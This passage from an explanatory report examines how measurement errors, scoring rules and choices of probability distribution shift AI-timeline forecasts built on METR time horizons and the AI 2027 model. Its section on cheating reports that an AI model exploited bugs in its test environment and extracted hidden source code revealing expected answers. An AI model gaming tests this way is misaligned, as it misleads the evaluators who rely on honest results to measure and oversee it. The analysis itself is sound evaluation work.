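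The note concludes that reasonable choices mostly lower recent 50% horizons but generally keep them inside the confidence intervals. It lists the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, along with human time being a very imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. But an estimate can change a lot and still stay inside an interval whose upper end is more than ten times its lower end. Using only private tasks and correcting for noise gives 5 hours 20 minutes, roughly the bottom of the interval. Since most of the changes lower the horizon, a forecaster has reason to use a central estimate below 12 hours as well as a wide interval.

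### Bias in the level and bias in the slope

A forecast from the trend takes its starting level from the latest horizon and its growth rate from the increase over older ones. In the running example, a starting level of 16 hours, a doubling time of 4 months and a threshold of 2,000 hours gave a wait of about 28 months.

Suppose every true horizon is 35% lower than its measured value. The growth rate is unaffected because the ratios between AI models stay the same, but the true starting level is log2(1/0.65) = 0.62 doublings further from the threshold. At 4 months per doubling, the milestone comes 2.5 months later.

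Now suppose that only the latest horizon is too high, and that the forecaster calculated the growth rate from six doublings over the past 24 months. The error affects the forecast in two ways:

1. The true growth was 6 − 0.62 = 5.38 doublings, so the doubling time is 24/5.38 = 4.46 months.
2. The distance to the threshold is 6.97 + 0.62 = 7.59 doublings.
3. The wait is 7.59 × 4.46 = 34 months.

The same measurement error now delays the milestone by 6 months. In general, if the latest horizon is δ doublings too high, the delay is

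τ × δ × (k + n) / (k − δ)

where k is the number of doublings in the record and n the number still to come according to the uncorrected data. With an error in the level alone, the delay is just τ × δ. Applied to the running example, METR's checks give these delays:

| Possible error | Reduction in the latest horizon | Delay if all horizons fall equally | Delay if only the latest falls |
|---|---|---|---|
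| Regularization (already corrected) | 20% | 1.3 months | 2.9 months |
| Noisy task lengths, central estimate | 30% | 2.1 months | 4.9 months |
| Shape of the curve, largest effect | 35% | 2.5 months | 6.0 months |
| Private tasks only | 40% | 2.9 months | 7.3 months |
| Noisy task lengths, upper limit | 60% | 5.3 months | 14.7 months |

These errors overlap, so their delays should not be added together. The last column is closer to what METR found, because the changes affected Claude Opus 4.6 much more than older AI models, but it still overstates the effect on a trend line fitted to many points. With 11 evenly spaced AI models, an error in the last one changes the slope slightly less than half as much as in the two-point calculation, so the 35% error would lengthen the wait to about 32 months instead of 34.

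A longer record also reduces the effect of measurement errors. Twelve doublings over 48 months give the same 4-month doubling time as six over 24, but the 35% error then causes a delay of about 4 months. METR makes a similar argument for its trend since 2019. Its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so even if the longest tasks were really half as long as estimated, the doubling time would change by only about 8%. The trend since 2024 is more sensitive to such errors. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that METR has so few human completion times for the long tasks that a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead it to misjudge how much growth accelerated in 2025.

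The uneven difficulty that Fithian found is also a problem for the recent trend. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was roughly seven doublings longer. The first 2.3 of those doublings covered the range up to 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. If later doublings are harder, a growth rate that includes these early ones is too fast to extrapolate.

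### Errors that would bring the date forward

Some of METR's conventions make horizons too short. METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. But a failure after five hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. ErnestScribbler estimates that including the failures would raise horizons by 28–47%, which is 0.4 to 0.6 doublings, or about two months at a 4-month doubling time. METR also uses the geometric mean of completion times, and an ordinary average would be about 25% higher.

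Other conventions have the opposite effect. The people METR times are new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who does similar work every day.

The effect on a forecast depends on how the forecaster chose the threshold. If a threshold of 2,000 hours means the work of someone under METR's test conditions, a new convention for measuring human time changes h and H by the same factor, so the number of doublings stays the same. If the threshold means a year's work by an experienced employee, only h changes, and so does the forecast date. Many forecasts don't specify which kind of hours they use.

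Doubling times were more stable in ErnestScribbler's analysis, changing by less than 10% in every variation. For the running example, 10% is just under three months. Including the random uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, so recent horizons would be too low and growth would be faster than METR reports.

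### When an AI model cheats

The scoring rule caused little trouble until AI models began to exploit the tests. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public AI model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

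METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways, and the last column gives the wait for 2,000 hours at 4 months per doubling:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 30 months |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 19 months |
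| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given | under 12 months |

Counting these attempts as failures can understate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing AI models. That is a sensible judgement about one system, but a horizon chosen because it fits the trend is not independent evidence for the trend. The choice of scoring rule moves the milestone by 18 months, and the standard interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't include the other two estimates.

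### Benchmark tasks and real research

The largest possible bias comes from the kind of work METR measures. In its January note on limitations, METR reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for vision-based computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter. A forecast for a milestone that requires such tasks would have to add 5 to 7 doublings, or about two years at a 4-month doubling time.

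Newsroom America reports that, for the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked AI models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon based only on tasks that a computer can check would not reflect these weaknesses.

Data from inside AI companies suggest how much shorter time horizons might be on real work. Naam estimates the horizon at an 80% success rate to be about 9 minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolated from general capability scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also argues that progress on real work is much slower than the METR trend implies, which would make the trend's slope wrong as well as its level.

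The underlying figures allow a rough check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. A logistic curve fitted for each month through the middle of the two ranges crosses 50% at a task length of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of about 5 months, which is close to METR's. Extended to 80%, the same curves give 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is very slow growth. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, especially this far outside the data, but the calculation suggests that Naam's conclusion about speed depends heavily on the 80% success rate.

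In either case, the lower starting level delays the forecast. Starting from 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, with a doubling time of 5 months, reaching the 2,000-hour threshold takes 9.8 doublings, or 49 months. That puts it in November 2030, compared with September 2028 in the running example. Part of this gap may reflect different units, since OpenAI's estimates describe work in its own research environment and METR's times come from people new to the task. A forecaster who uses OpenAI's data would therefore need to set the threshold in the same kind of hours.

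## Choosing distributions for uncertain inputs

Before a Monte Carlo simulation can draw a doubling time from a range like "2.5 to 9 months", the forecaster has to decide how likely each value in and around the range is. If the range is an 80% interval, it fixes only the 10th and 90th percentiles. Many distributions share those two percentiles but differ in their extreme values, which produce the earliest and latest dates.

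### From an 80% interval to a distribution

The range of 2.5 to 9 months comes from the AI 2027 timelines model. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used it for the doubling time of the time horizon as of March 2025. They chose a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. For an interval from L to U, the conversion has three steps:

1. The median is the geometric mean of the two ends, √(L × U). Here that is √(2.5 × 9), or 4.7 months.
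2. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm, σ, is ln(U/L) / 2.56. Here it is 0.50.
3. In each run, the simulation draws a number z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and uses median × e^(σz) as the doubling time.

The mean of a lognormal is median × e^(σ²/2), here 5.4 months. Other distributions with the same interval give different results (the inverse Gaussian's interval differs by about 1%):

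| Distribution | Median (months) | Mean (months) | Chance of less than 2 months | Chance of more than 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4% | 3% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4% | 3% |
| Log-uniform | 4.7 | 5.3 | none | none |
| Triangular, with its peak at 4 months | 5.2 | 5.5 | 6% | almost none |
| Normal (bell curve) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 7% | 1% |

The normal distribution is unsuitable because about 1% of its runs would have a negative doubling time.

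A lognormal distribution treats errors as ratios, so the true value is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. It suits quantities that result from multiplying many independent factors, and it allows any value above zero.

A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to any two ranges within its limits whose endpoints have the same ratio. A doubling time between 3 and 4 months is therefore as likely as one between 6 and 8. Here the limits are 2.1 and 10.6 months, and values outside them are impossible. The distribution suits a forecaster who trusts the limits but has no opinion about where the value lies between them.

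A triangular distribution needs a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. It is easy to explain, but it rules out everything beyond its limits, in this example 0.5 and 12 months.

If the logarithm of the time horizon rises at a steady average rate with random fluctuations, the time until the horizon doubles follows an inverse Gaussian distribution.

Choosing a central interval for a lognormal distribution also fixes its median, which is the geometric mean of the interval's endpoints. Lifland put the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs between 1 month and 1,200 years, which makes the median 10 years. The implied median can conflict with what a forecaster believes. Forecasters at FutureSearch estimated how long AI systems would need to learn to work without automatic feedback, giving a median of 18.3 months and an 80% interval of 1.7 to 58 months. The geometric mean of those endpoints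 is 9.9 months, so a simulation that follows the model's stated rule would use a median just over half as long as theirs.

The mean of a wide lognormal distribution can be far above its median. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* includes an estimate of how much text a human judge would need to distinguish an AI model's output from an expert's. An internal poll produced an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The lognormal with this interval has a median of about 21,000 tokens and a mean of about 114,000.

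### Doubling times and growth rates

Suppose a forecaster knows only that the doubling time is between 2 and 12 months, and wants to treat all the possibilities equally. The same range can be written as a growth rate of 1 to 6 doublings a year. Spreading the probability evenly over the doubling time gives a different forecast from spreading it evenly over the growth rate:

| Probability spread evenly over | Chance of more than 3 doublings a year | Median doubling time | Median wait for seven doublings |
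|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 20% | 7.0 months | 49 months |
| Growth rate | 60% | 3.4 months | 24 months |
| Logarithm of either | 39% | 4.9 months | 34 months |

Equal steps in doubling time are unequal steps in growth rate. Going from 2 months to 3 reduces growth from 6 doublings a year to 4, while going from 11 months to 12 hardly changes it. If the doubling time τ has probability density p(τ), the density of the growth rate g = 12/τ is

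p(12/g) × 12/g²

The factor 12/g² shifts probability towards slow growth when p is flat.

Using logarithms avoids this problem. Because log(12/τ) = log 12 − log τ, an even spread over the logarithm of the doubling time τ is also an even spread over the logarithm of the growth rate 12/τ. Similarly, if the doubling time is lognormal, the growth rate is lognormal with the same σ. This is a good reason to use logarithms for a quantity that people express both as a doubling time and as a growth rate.

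The choice of distribution can affect a model's main conclusion. Davidson and Houlden's software-progress model simulates how fast AI software would improve once AI systems could do all AI research. In the model, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress initially accelerates if r is greater than 1. They gave r a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, which implies a 58% chance of acceleration. A uniform distribution over the same range would have implied 81%.

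### Johnson's objection to the AI 2027 model

Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps model is a more complex version of the AI 2027 timelines model. It estimates when AI systems will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and then adds the time to cross several gaps between that level and a superhuman coder. To cross one of these gaps, the time horizon must grow from a median of about 2.7 hours to a median of about 89 hours, or five doublings.

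Lifland and Jurkovic used an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18 months for the doubling time at this stage. They made this interval wider than the March 2025 one because the trend might have changed by then and the starting tasks would differ from METR's. They also lowered the median, partly because they expected METR's trend to overshoot their milestone on some kinds of difficulty. They combined these adjustments by intuition.

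| | March 2025 | When AI reaches the top RE-Bench level |
|---|---|---|
| 80% interval | 2.5 to 9 months | 0.5 to 18 months |
| Median | 4.7 months | 3 months |
| Mean | 5.4 months | 8 months |
| Mode | 3.7 months | 0.4 months |
| Chance of less than 1 month | 0.1% | 22% |

The wider distribution also puts nearly 4% on doubling times below a quarter of a month, or roughly a week.

Peter Johnson objected in 2025 that the model's early dates now came from the width of the distribution and had little to do with the estimated growth rate. From the first distribution to the second, the mean doubling time gets longer, but the 10th percentile falls to a fifth of its earlier value, so five doublings take 2.5 months or less in a tenth of runs. Johnson compared this to increasing the noise in a stock-market model and then concluding that some companies have enormous potential.

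He proposed an inverse Gaussian instead. It has two parameters, the mean μ and a shape parameter λ, and its variance is μ³/λ. Matching the mean and variance of the wide lognormal gives μ = 7.97 and λ = 1.315. Johnson argued that μ/λ should be far below 2/ln 2 (about 2.9) for a doubling process, but these values give 6.1.

The ratio μ/λ equals the variance divided by the square of the mean, so Johnson's test limits the spread relative to the mean. If growth fluctuates randomly, the test requires half the variance of monthly log growth to be much smaller than its mean. At 6.1, the fluctuations outweigh the average growth.

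Lifland asked how much this mattered, since his plot of the lognormal and its matching inverse Gaussian showed very similar curves. But the parameters he used, 5.37 and 18.94, match the March 2025 distribution, whose ratio of 0.28 easily passes the test. Johnson first said that both versions of the AI 2027 model had the problem to a high degree. He later agreed that only the wider distribution was in the range where uncertainty drives the early dates.

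Even there, switching to an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance would not make the forecast later. The median falls from 3 months to 2.1, and the 10th and 90th percentiles hardly change, at 0.44 and 18.7 months. The switch does reduce the chance of a doubling in under three days from 0.7% to 0.03%.

Johnson expected the forecast to become much later if the mean stayed at 8 months and λ increased, which narrows the distribution. If λ is 28, the 10th percentile becomes 3.7 months, the median becomes 7.0 months, and the spread relative to the mean is the same as in March 2025. Johnson did not claim that this change was the right correction, and he saw no good solution that would keep the model intact.

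The effect of narrowing the distribution depends on whether the mean or the median stays the same. Suppose the distribution remains lognormal but σ falls from 1.4 to 0.5:

| | Chance that five doublings take under 3 months | Chance that they take under 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 12% | 44% |
| Narrower, median still 3 months | under 0.1% | 33% |
| Narrower, mean still 8 months | under 0.1% | 2% |

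Johnson is right about the fastest runs, which disappear in both cases. But if the median of 3 months is right, the model still gives a substantial chance of crossing the gap within a year. Lifland and Jurkovic's interval implies that median directly, whereas the mean of 8 months comes largely from the long tail of slow growth.

The objection also depends on what the uncertainty represents. If there is a single unknown long-run doubling time, a simulation should use the same draw for all five doublings, and the inverse Gaussian has no special justification. If the interval instead describes how much individual doublings vary, the simulation should draw a new value for each. Five independent draws have at most a 0.2% chance of totalling 2.5 months or less, compared with 10% when one draw is used for all five doublings.

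A lognormal is defensible because Lifland and Jurkovic's reasons mostly concern an unknown underlying rate. Those reasons give much less support for an interval that starts as low as two weeks, so the objection is stronger against the interval than against the type of distribution.

Johnson thought the model overstated the chance that a superhuman coder already existed or was about to arrive, and that a thinner tail of fast doublings would make it more convincing. He said the change would make him more confident in a date before 2030. In his May 2025 revision, Lifland lists seven changes and credits Johnson with suggesting or inspiring all of them, but none replaces the lognormal.

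### Delays with a common cause

After choosing a distribution for each input, the forecaster must decide how the inputs vary together. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021), a paper on software for uncertainty calculations, distinguishes between independence, perfect dependence (two quantities always rise together) and opposite dependence (one always falls as the other rises).

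Suppose a milestone requires two steps in sequence, each equally likely to take 3 months or 12. If the steps are independent, there is a 25% chance that the total is 6 months, a 50% chance that it is 15 and a 25% chance that it is 24. If both steps always take the same time, the total is either 6 or 24 months, with equal probability. If one step always takes 3 months when the other takes 12, the total is always 15. The average is 15 months in all three cases, so dependence here changes only the spread.

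The effect grows with the number of steps. Consider five delays, each lognormal with a median of 6 months and an 80% interval from 3 to 12. The figures for partial and no correlation are approximate:

| Correlation between the delays | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of 18 months or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 24 months | 34 months | 47 months | under 1% |
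| 0.7 | 17 months | 31 months | 57 months | 12% |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 15 months | 30 months | 60 months | 17% |

Delays partly cancel if they are independent, but not if they have a common cause. If scarce computing power slows AI research, it may also slow every later step. Assuming independence would halve the width of the 80% interval in this example and nearly eliminate the chance of an early arrival.

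Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7 for their gaps because the difficulties of acquiring the different capabilities are probably related. Each run has three steps:

1. Draw one number for each gap from a multivariate normal distribution, a set of bell curves with chosen correlations between them.
2. Convert each number to a percentile of its own bell curve. A value of 1.28, for instance, is the 90th percentile.
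3. Read off the length at that percentile from the gap's own distribution.

Giving every pair a correlation of 0.7 is the same as calculating each number as √0.7 × c + √0.3 × e, where c is a random number shared by all the gaps and e is a separate random number for each gap. The shared number accounts for 70% of the variance and could represent how hard AI progress turns out to be in general.

This method is an example of a copula, a function that describes how quantities vary together without changing their individual distributions. A forecaster can therefore raise the correlation without revising any of the 80% intervals. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, warns that assuming independence without justification can give probability to implausible combinations of inputs and understate the range of outcomes. In Iskandar's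 illustrative model, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave narrower ranges.

The correlations also have to be consistent with each other. If x always rises with z and y always falls as z rises, x and y can't be independent. A forecaster who fills in a large table of correlations by intuition can easily make this kind of mistake.

Positive correlation between inputs can narrow a forecast. When a model multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings, the spread of dates would be narrower if slow growth tended to go with fewer doublings. Accelerating growth also links the starting horizon to the doubling time.

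### Why a run at median settings is not the median run

In the example of five delays, the medians add up to 30 months, but the median of the total is 34 months if the delays are independent. The average of several positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean, so the total in every run is at least five times the geometric mean of the delays, and usually more. The geometric mean is lognormal with a median of 6 months, so five times the geometric mean exceeds 30 months in half of all runs. The median of the total therefore exceeds the sum of the medians unless the delays are fully correlated.

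The difference can be large when the distributions are wide. Lifland's medians for the six gaps other than the time horizon add up to about 25 months, but the means add up to about 68. The mean of the total is about 68 months however the gaps are correlated, because means always add. These figures are for progress at its 2024 rate, before any adjustment for faster research.

Setting every input to its median produces one easily understood scenario, but the date in that scenario can be earlier than the middle of the simulated distribution. The AI Futures Project publishes both dates for its models and notes that they sometimes differ significantly.

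Some inputs don't have a useful median, such as the choice between forms of growth in the simpler, time-horizon version of the AI 2027 model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), median values for the other parameters give a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth accelerates and in September 2028 if it is exponential. A forecaster who publishes only one of these dates leaves out the 20-month difference due to this choice.

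### What published models assume about dependence

In METR's simpler model, Thomas Kwa draws all the parameters independently from triangular distributions. Two exponents determine how much research output rises with labour and with computing power. Kwa calculates them from two of the drawn parameters, their total (between 0.8 and 1) and labour's share of it (between 0.12 and 0.35). If the total is 0.9 and labour's share rises from 0.12 to 0.35, the labour exponent rises from 0.11 to 0.32 and the computing exponent falls from 0.79 to 0.59. The exponents are therefore dependent, even though Kwa draws the total and the share independently.

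Davidson and Houlden also draw their four inputs independently. Three have log-uniform distributions: r; the initial speed-up from automating AI research; and p, which measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work in parallel. The fourth, the distance to the limits of AI software, has a uniform distribution from 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

Davidson and Houlden considered drawing the more basic quantities behind r and p instead. In their equations, r equals p/β, where β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. The historical evidence is mainly about r, since it compares the growth of software with the growth of research effort. If p is higher than expected, β must also be higher to fit that evidence. Drawing p and β independently would ignore this connection and produce values of r that the evidence makes unlikely. They thought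 a more sophisticated method was possible but did not expect it to change their main result much.

Both models show that a forecaster needs to know which quantities the simulation samples before judging whether to assume they are independent. That assumption is most defensible for quantities estimated from separate evidence.

The AI Futures Model explicitly correlates its parameters for how fast coding ability improves with those for how fast research taste improves. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In 17% of all simulations, improvements in research taste alone would accelerate progress after full automation at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model with its median settings. The same is true in 35% of the simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. The specified correlations explain only part of this difference, because some parameters directly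 affect the speed of progress both before and after full automation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the model, was not sure that early arrival and fast later progress go together. A later arrival would leave more time for computing power to accumulate, which could make later progress extremely fast. Choosing a correlation coefficient therefore requires a judgement about how AI development works, just as choosing any other parameter does, and forecasters can disagree even about its sign.

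Correlation also matters when forecasters combine methods. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a revision of the AI Futures Model that uses three methods to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, and each forecaster chooses how to weight them. Combining methods reduces the effect of a mistake in one of them, but not the effect of a mistaken assumption that all three share.

When no evidence supports a particular correlation, Iskandar recommends calculating the lowest and highest probability of each outcome over every form of dependence consistent with the individual distributions. A forecaster who doesn't want to do that calculation can at least run the simulation with correlations of 0 and 1. These two runs don't cover every possible form of dependence, but in the five-delay example they would show that the chance of arrival within 18 months could be under 1% or as high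 as 17%.

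## Parameters that make growth accelerate: the AI 2027 model

In many runs of the time-horizon version of the AI 2027 timelines model, the doubling time changes from one doubling to the next. Lifland gave 45% of his runs accelerating (superexponential) growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and Jurkovic gave it 40%. Growth is exponential in another 45–50% of runs, and in the last 10% each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic drew the initial doubling time and the threshold from wide distributions, but they fixed the reduction at 10% in every accelerating run, and this value largely determines the model's earliest dates.

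### How shortening doublings add up

If the first doubling takes τ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the shortening rate, then n doublings take

T = τ × [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)^(n−1)]

Multiplying both sides by (1 − α) moves every term one place along. Subtracting the result from the original line cancels everything except the first term and the new last one, which leaves αT = τ × [1 − (1 − α)^n]. Therefore

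T = τ × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

As n increases, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero and T approaches τ/α. With the model's τ of 4.5 months and an α of 10%, the limit is 45 months, however many doublings the milestone requires. Lowering α to 5% doubles the limit to 90 months, and raising it to 15% cuts the limit to 30 months.

The model starts in March 2025 from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Jurkovic's median threshold for a superhuman coder is 1.5 working months (250 hours), which is 10.0 doublings away. Lifland's is 10 working years (20,000 hours), or 16.3 doublings.

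| Shortening rate α | Wait for 1.5 working months | Wait for 10 working years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% (doublings get longer) | 71 months | 168 months | none |
| 0 (exponential) | 45 months | 73 months | none |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months |

These waits don't include the model's other steps. The model also adds a median of 4 months for making the system fast and cheap enough, adjusts by about a month for the gap between companies' internal and public models, and speeds up progress as AI systems begin to help with research.

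Solving the same equation for the horizon after t months gives

h(t) = h × (1 − αt/τ)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

When α is 10%, the exponent is about −6.6. The bracket reaches zero at 45 months, which makes the horizon infinite, and after that the formula gives meaningless complex numbers. No simulation run reaches 45 months, because each one stops when the horizon reaches the threshold.

It is hard to estimate α from measurements in the early years. In February 2026, eleven months after the start, the formula gives a horizon of 1.6 hours with an α of 10% and 1.4 hours with an α of zero. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was a little over one hour, and reasonable changes in method could have doubled it. Three years after the start, the formula gives about five working years with an α of 10% and 64 hours with an α of zero.

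### How a fixed shortening rate hides other doubts

In the exponential case, each extra doubling adds τ. With a positive α, it adds τ × (1 − α)^n, which shrinks as the threshold rises. At an α of 10%, one more doubling adds 1.6 months at Jurkovic's median threshold and 0.8 months at Lifland's.

Under exponential growth, the ends of Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold (1 month and 1,200 years) give waits of 42 and 104 months. With an α of 10%, the waits are 28 and 41 months, so the very wide uncertainty about what a superhuman coder requires changes its estimated arrival by only about a year. Lowering α from 15% to 5%, with the threshold held at 10 years, lengthens the wait from 28 to 51 months. This 23-month change is nearly twice as large as the one from varying the threshold at an α of 10%.

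The earlier rule for combining errors shows the same thing. Close to the limit, T is approximately τ/α, so

log T ≈ log τ − log α

The result no longer depends on the number of doublings, so nearly all the remaining spread must come from τ and α. Lifland and Jurkovic let only τ vary.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) reports that a Reddit user showed this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The change adds almost 36 doublings, which would take another 161 months, or more than 13 years, under exponential growth. At an α of 10%, the wait for Lifland's threshold rises by only 8 months, from 37 to just under 45. The simulated distribution still peaked in mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

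Lifland at first defended the model by pointing to the median, which had been in 2027. His point is correct, but it doesn't justify the early dates. A lower starting horizon barely delays the 40% to 45% of runs that accelerate, while the rest become very slow. Nearly all the distribution before the median therefore came from accelerating runs, whose dates hardly depended on how capable AI systems were. Lifland later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low.

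The test shows that the narrow spread of early dates was not evidence that the model's inputs were well known. It doesn't show that the forecast was wrong for the real starting value, since nobody believes that AI systems have a horizon of 15 nanoseconds.

### The critique of June 2025

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, derived the curve above from the model's verbal description and its code. The critique's main complaint about uncertainty concerned two inputs. Every run started at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's chart has visible error bars, and every accelerating run had an α of exactly 10%. titotal considered α one of the most influential parameters in the whole model and found no explanation of why it should be 10%.

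α did vary across Lifland's runs, but it took only three values: 10% in 45% of runs, zero (exponential growth) in another 45%, and −10% (slowing growth) in the rest. The model gave no probability to values in between, such as 3% or 5%, or to any above 10%. Fixing α at 10% for accelerating growth excluded reasonable dates on both sides of the resulting 37-month wait for Lifland's threshold. An α of 5% gives a wait of 51 months, about midway between that and the 73 months of exponential growth, and an α of 15% gives 28 months.

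Other values of α were easy to find. When titotal fitted the accelerating curve to METR's data, without any speed-up from AI research, he got an α of 8.4% and a doubling time of 4.6 months. These values give a limit of 55 months, ten more than in the model. In the graph published with *AI 2027*, each doubling gets 15% easier, according to the caption. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the timelines model had not produced this graph, which was meant only to give a rough sense of the model.

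The AI Futures Project later explained the higher rate partly as a rough allowance for AI systems' help with research, which the graph did not model separately. That is a workable shortcut. But it means that "10%" and "15%" described different things: acceleration without help from AI in one case and total acceleration in the other. (The curve also contained a coding error. It shortened each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.)

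### How well the replies hold up

The AI Futures Project replied that including uncertainty about the starting horizon was reasonable but would not change the result much. This is true within the published model, where halving the starting horizon delays an accelerating run by 0.8 to 1.6 months, depending on the threshold, compared with 4.5 months for an exponential run. Even a tenfold error, the size that one reanalysis of METR's data found for 80% horizons, would delay an accelerating run by only 2 to 5 months. But the effect is small because the model fixes α at a positive value, so the reply relies on the assumption that titotal was questioning.

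In response to the 15-nanosecond test, the organisation also argued that if growth accelerates, the doubling time depends on how capable AI systems are. A forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the starting doubling time, so that it is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. At an α of 10%, the doubling that ends at 15 minutes takes 4.5/0.9, or 5 months, the one before that takes 5.6 months, and so on. The 36 extra doublings then take about 159 years, so the model no longer gives the absurd result.

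This is a sound way to treat a world in which AI is less advanced, but the published code instead kept the doubling time at 4.5 months whatever the starting horizon. Adjusting the doubling time also undermines the claim that the starting horizon hardly matters. Halving the starting horizon then delays every accelerating run by 5 months, and reducing it tenfold delays every such run by 19 months.

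If measurement error has instead led METR to overestimate every horizon by a factor of two, the observed doubling time is still right. The delay is 0.8 to 1.6 months if α stays at 10%. If the acceleration depends on reaching a particular horizon, the delay is longer, because AI systems are further from that point than they seemed. A simulation that draws a starting horizon at random needs a rule for deciding which of these situations each draw represents.

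Before titotal's critique appeared, Lifland wrote in a forum discussion that he could add uncertainty to α, the shortening rate. When he and his colleagues tried it, the difference did not look large to him, though he said he might have been mistaken.

A rough calculation supports him on the spread. It uses only the accelerating runs and sets the threshold at 10 years. If α is always 10%, the model's lognormal doubling time, with an interval of 2.5 to 9 months, gives an 80% interval of about 21 to 74 months for the wait. If α instead follows a lognormal with a median of 10% and an 80% interval of 5% to 20%, the interval for the wait widens to roughly 17 to 79 months, and the median hardly moves. The doubling time is already so uncertain that a second uncertain input adds little, and the exponential runs widen the full distribution further.

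That test cannot show whether 10% is the right centre for α. Moving the centre to 5% delays the accelerating runs by about 14 months, and moving it to 15% brings them forward by about 9 months. A forecaster can spread α around a badly chosen centre, see little change in the result and wrongly conclude that the choice of centre doesn't matter. Lifland's test is therefore compatible with titotal's objection.

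**The May 2025 version.** Lifland's revised model gave α a distribution, which titotal called a clear improvement. It also changed when acceleration begins. About 90% of runs now accelerate eventually, but only 25% do so from the start. In the others, growth stays exponential until the horizon reaches a level chosen at random from a list. One level on the list is 0.045 working months, or about 7.5 hours. Here is how a run with that level reaches Lifland's median threshold, with τ at 4.5 months and α at 10%:

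1. The horizon grows exponentially from 15 minutes to 7.5 hours. That is 4.9 doublings, which take 22 months.
2. The remaining 11.4 doublings get steadily shorter and take 31 months.
3. The total is 53 months, compared with 37 if acceleration starts at once and 73 if it never starts.

titotal found the delayed start bizarre and saw no justification for it. Lifland answered that the case for acceleration is stronger at long horizons, but he was not sure that this was the right way to model it. Whatever its merits as a description of AI progress, the delay removes part of the earlier problem. During the exponential stretch a lower starting horizon costs the full 4.5 months per doubling, so most runs respond to the starting value again. The 25% that accelerate immediately still do not.

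### Help from AI in AI research

Growth in the model also accelerates because better AI systems speed up AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic applied this feedback to every run, so even the "exponential" ones grow faster than exponentially in calendar time.

They first calculated the wait in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Then they let the pace increase. If m₀ is the speed of algorithmic research at the start, relative to research without AI help, and m₁ is its speed when the superhuman coder arrives, the code used

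m = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^x

where x is the share of the distance covered so far. Algorithms account for half of AI progress in the model and computing power for the other half, which AI help does not speed up. The overall pace is therefore (m + 1)/2. The simulation moves forward one day at a time, adds that day's progress and stops when x reaches 1.

Lifland's median values were about 1.1 for m₀ and 8.5 for m₁. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code gave a speed of √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had intended something else. A speed of 1.1 means a speed-up of 0.1 over research without AI, and he wanted the speed-up to grow by a constant ratio:

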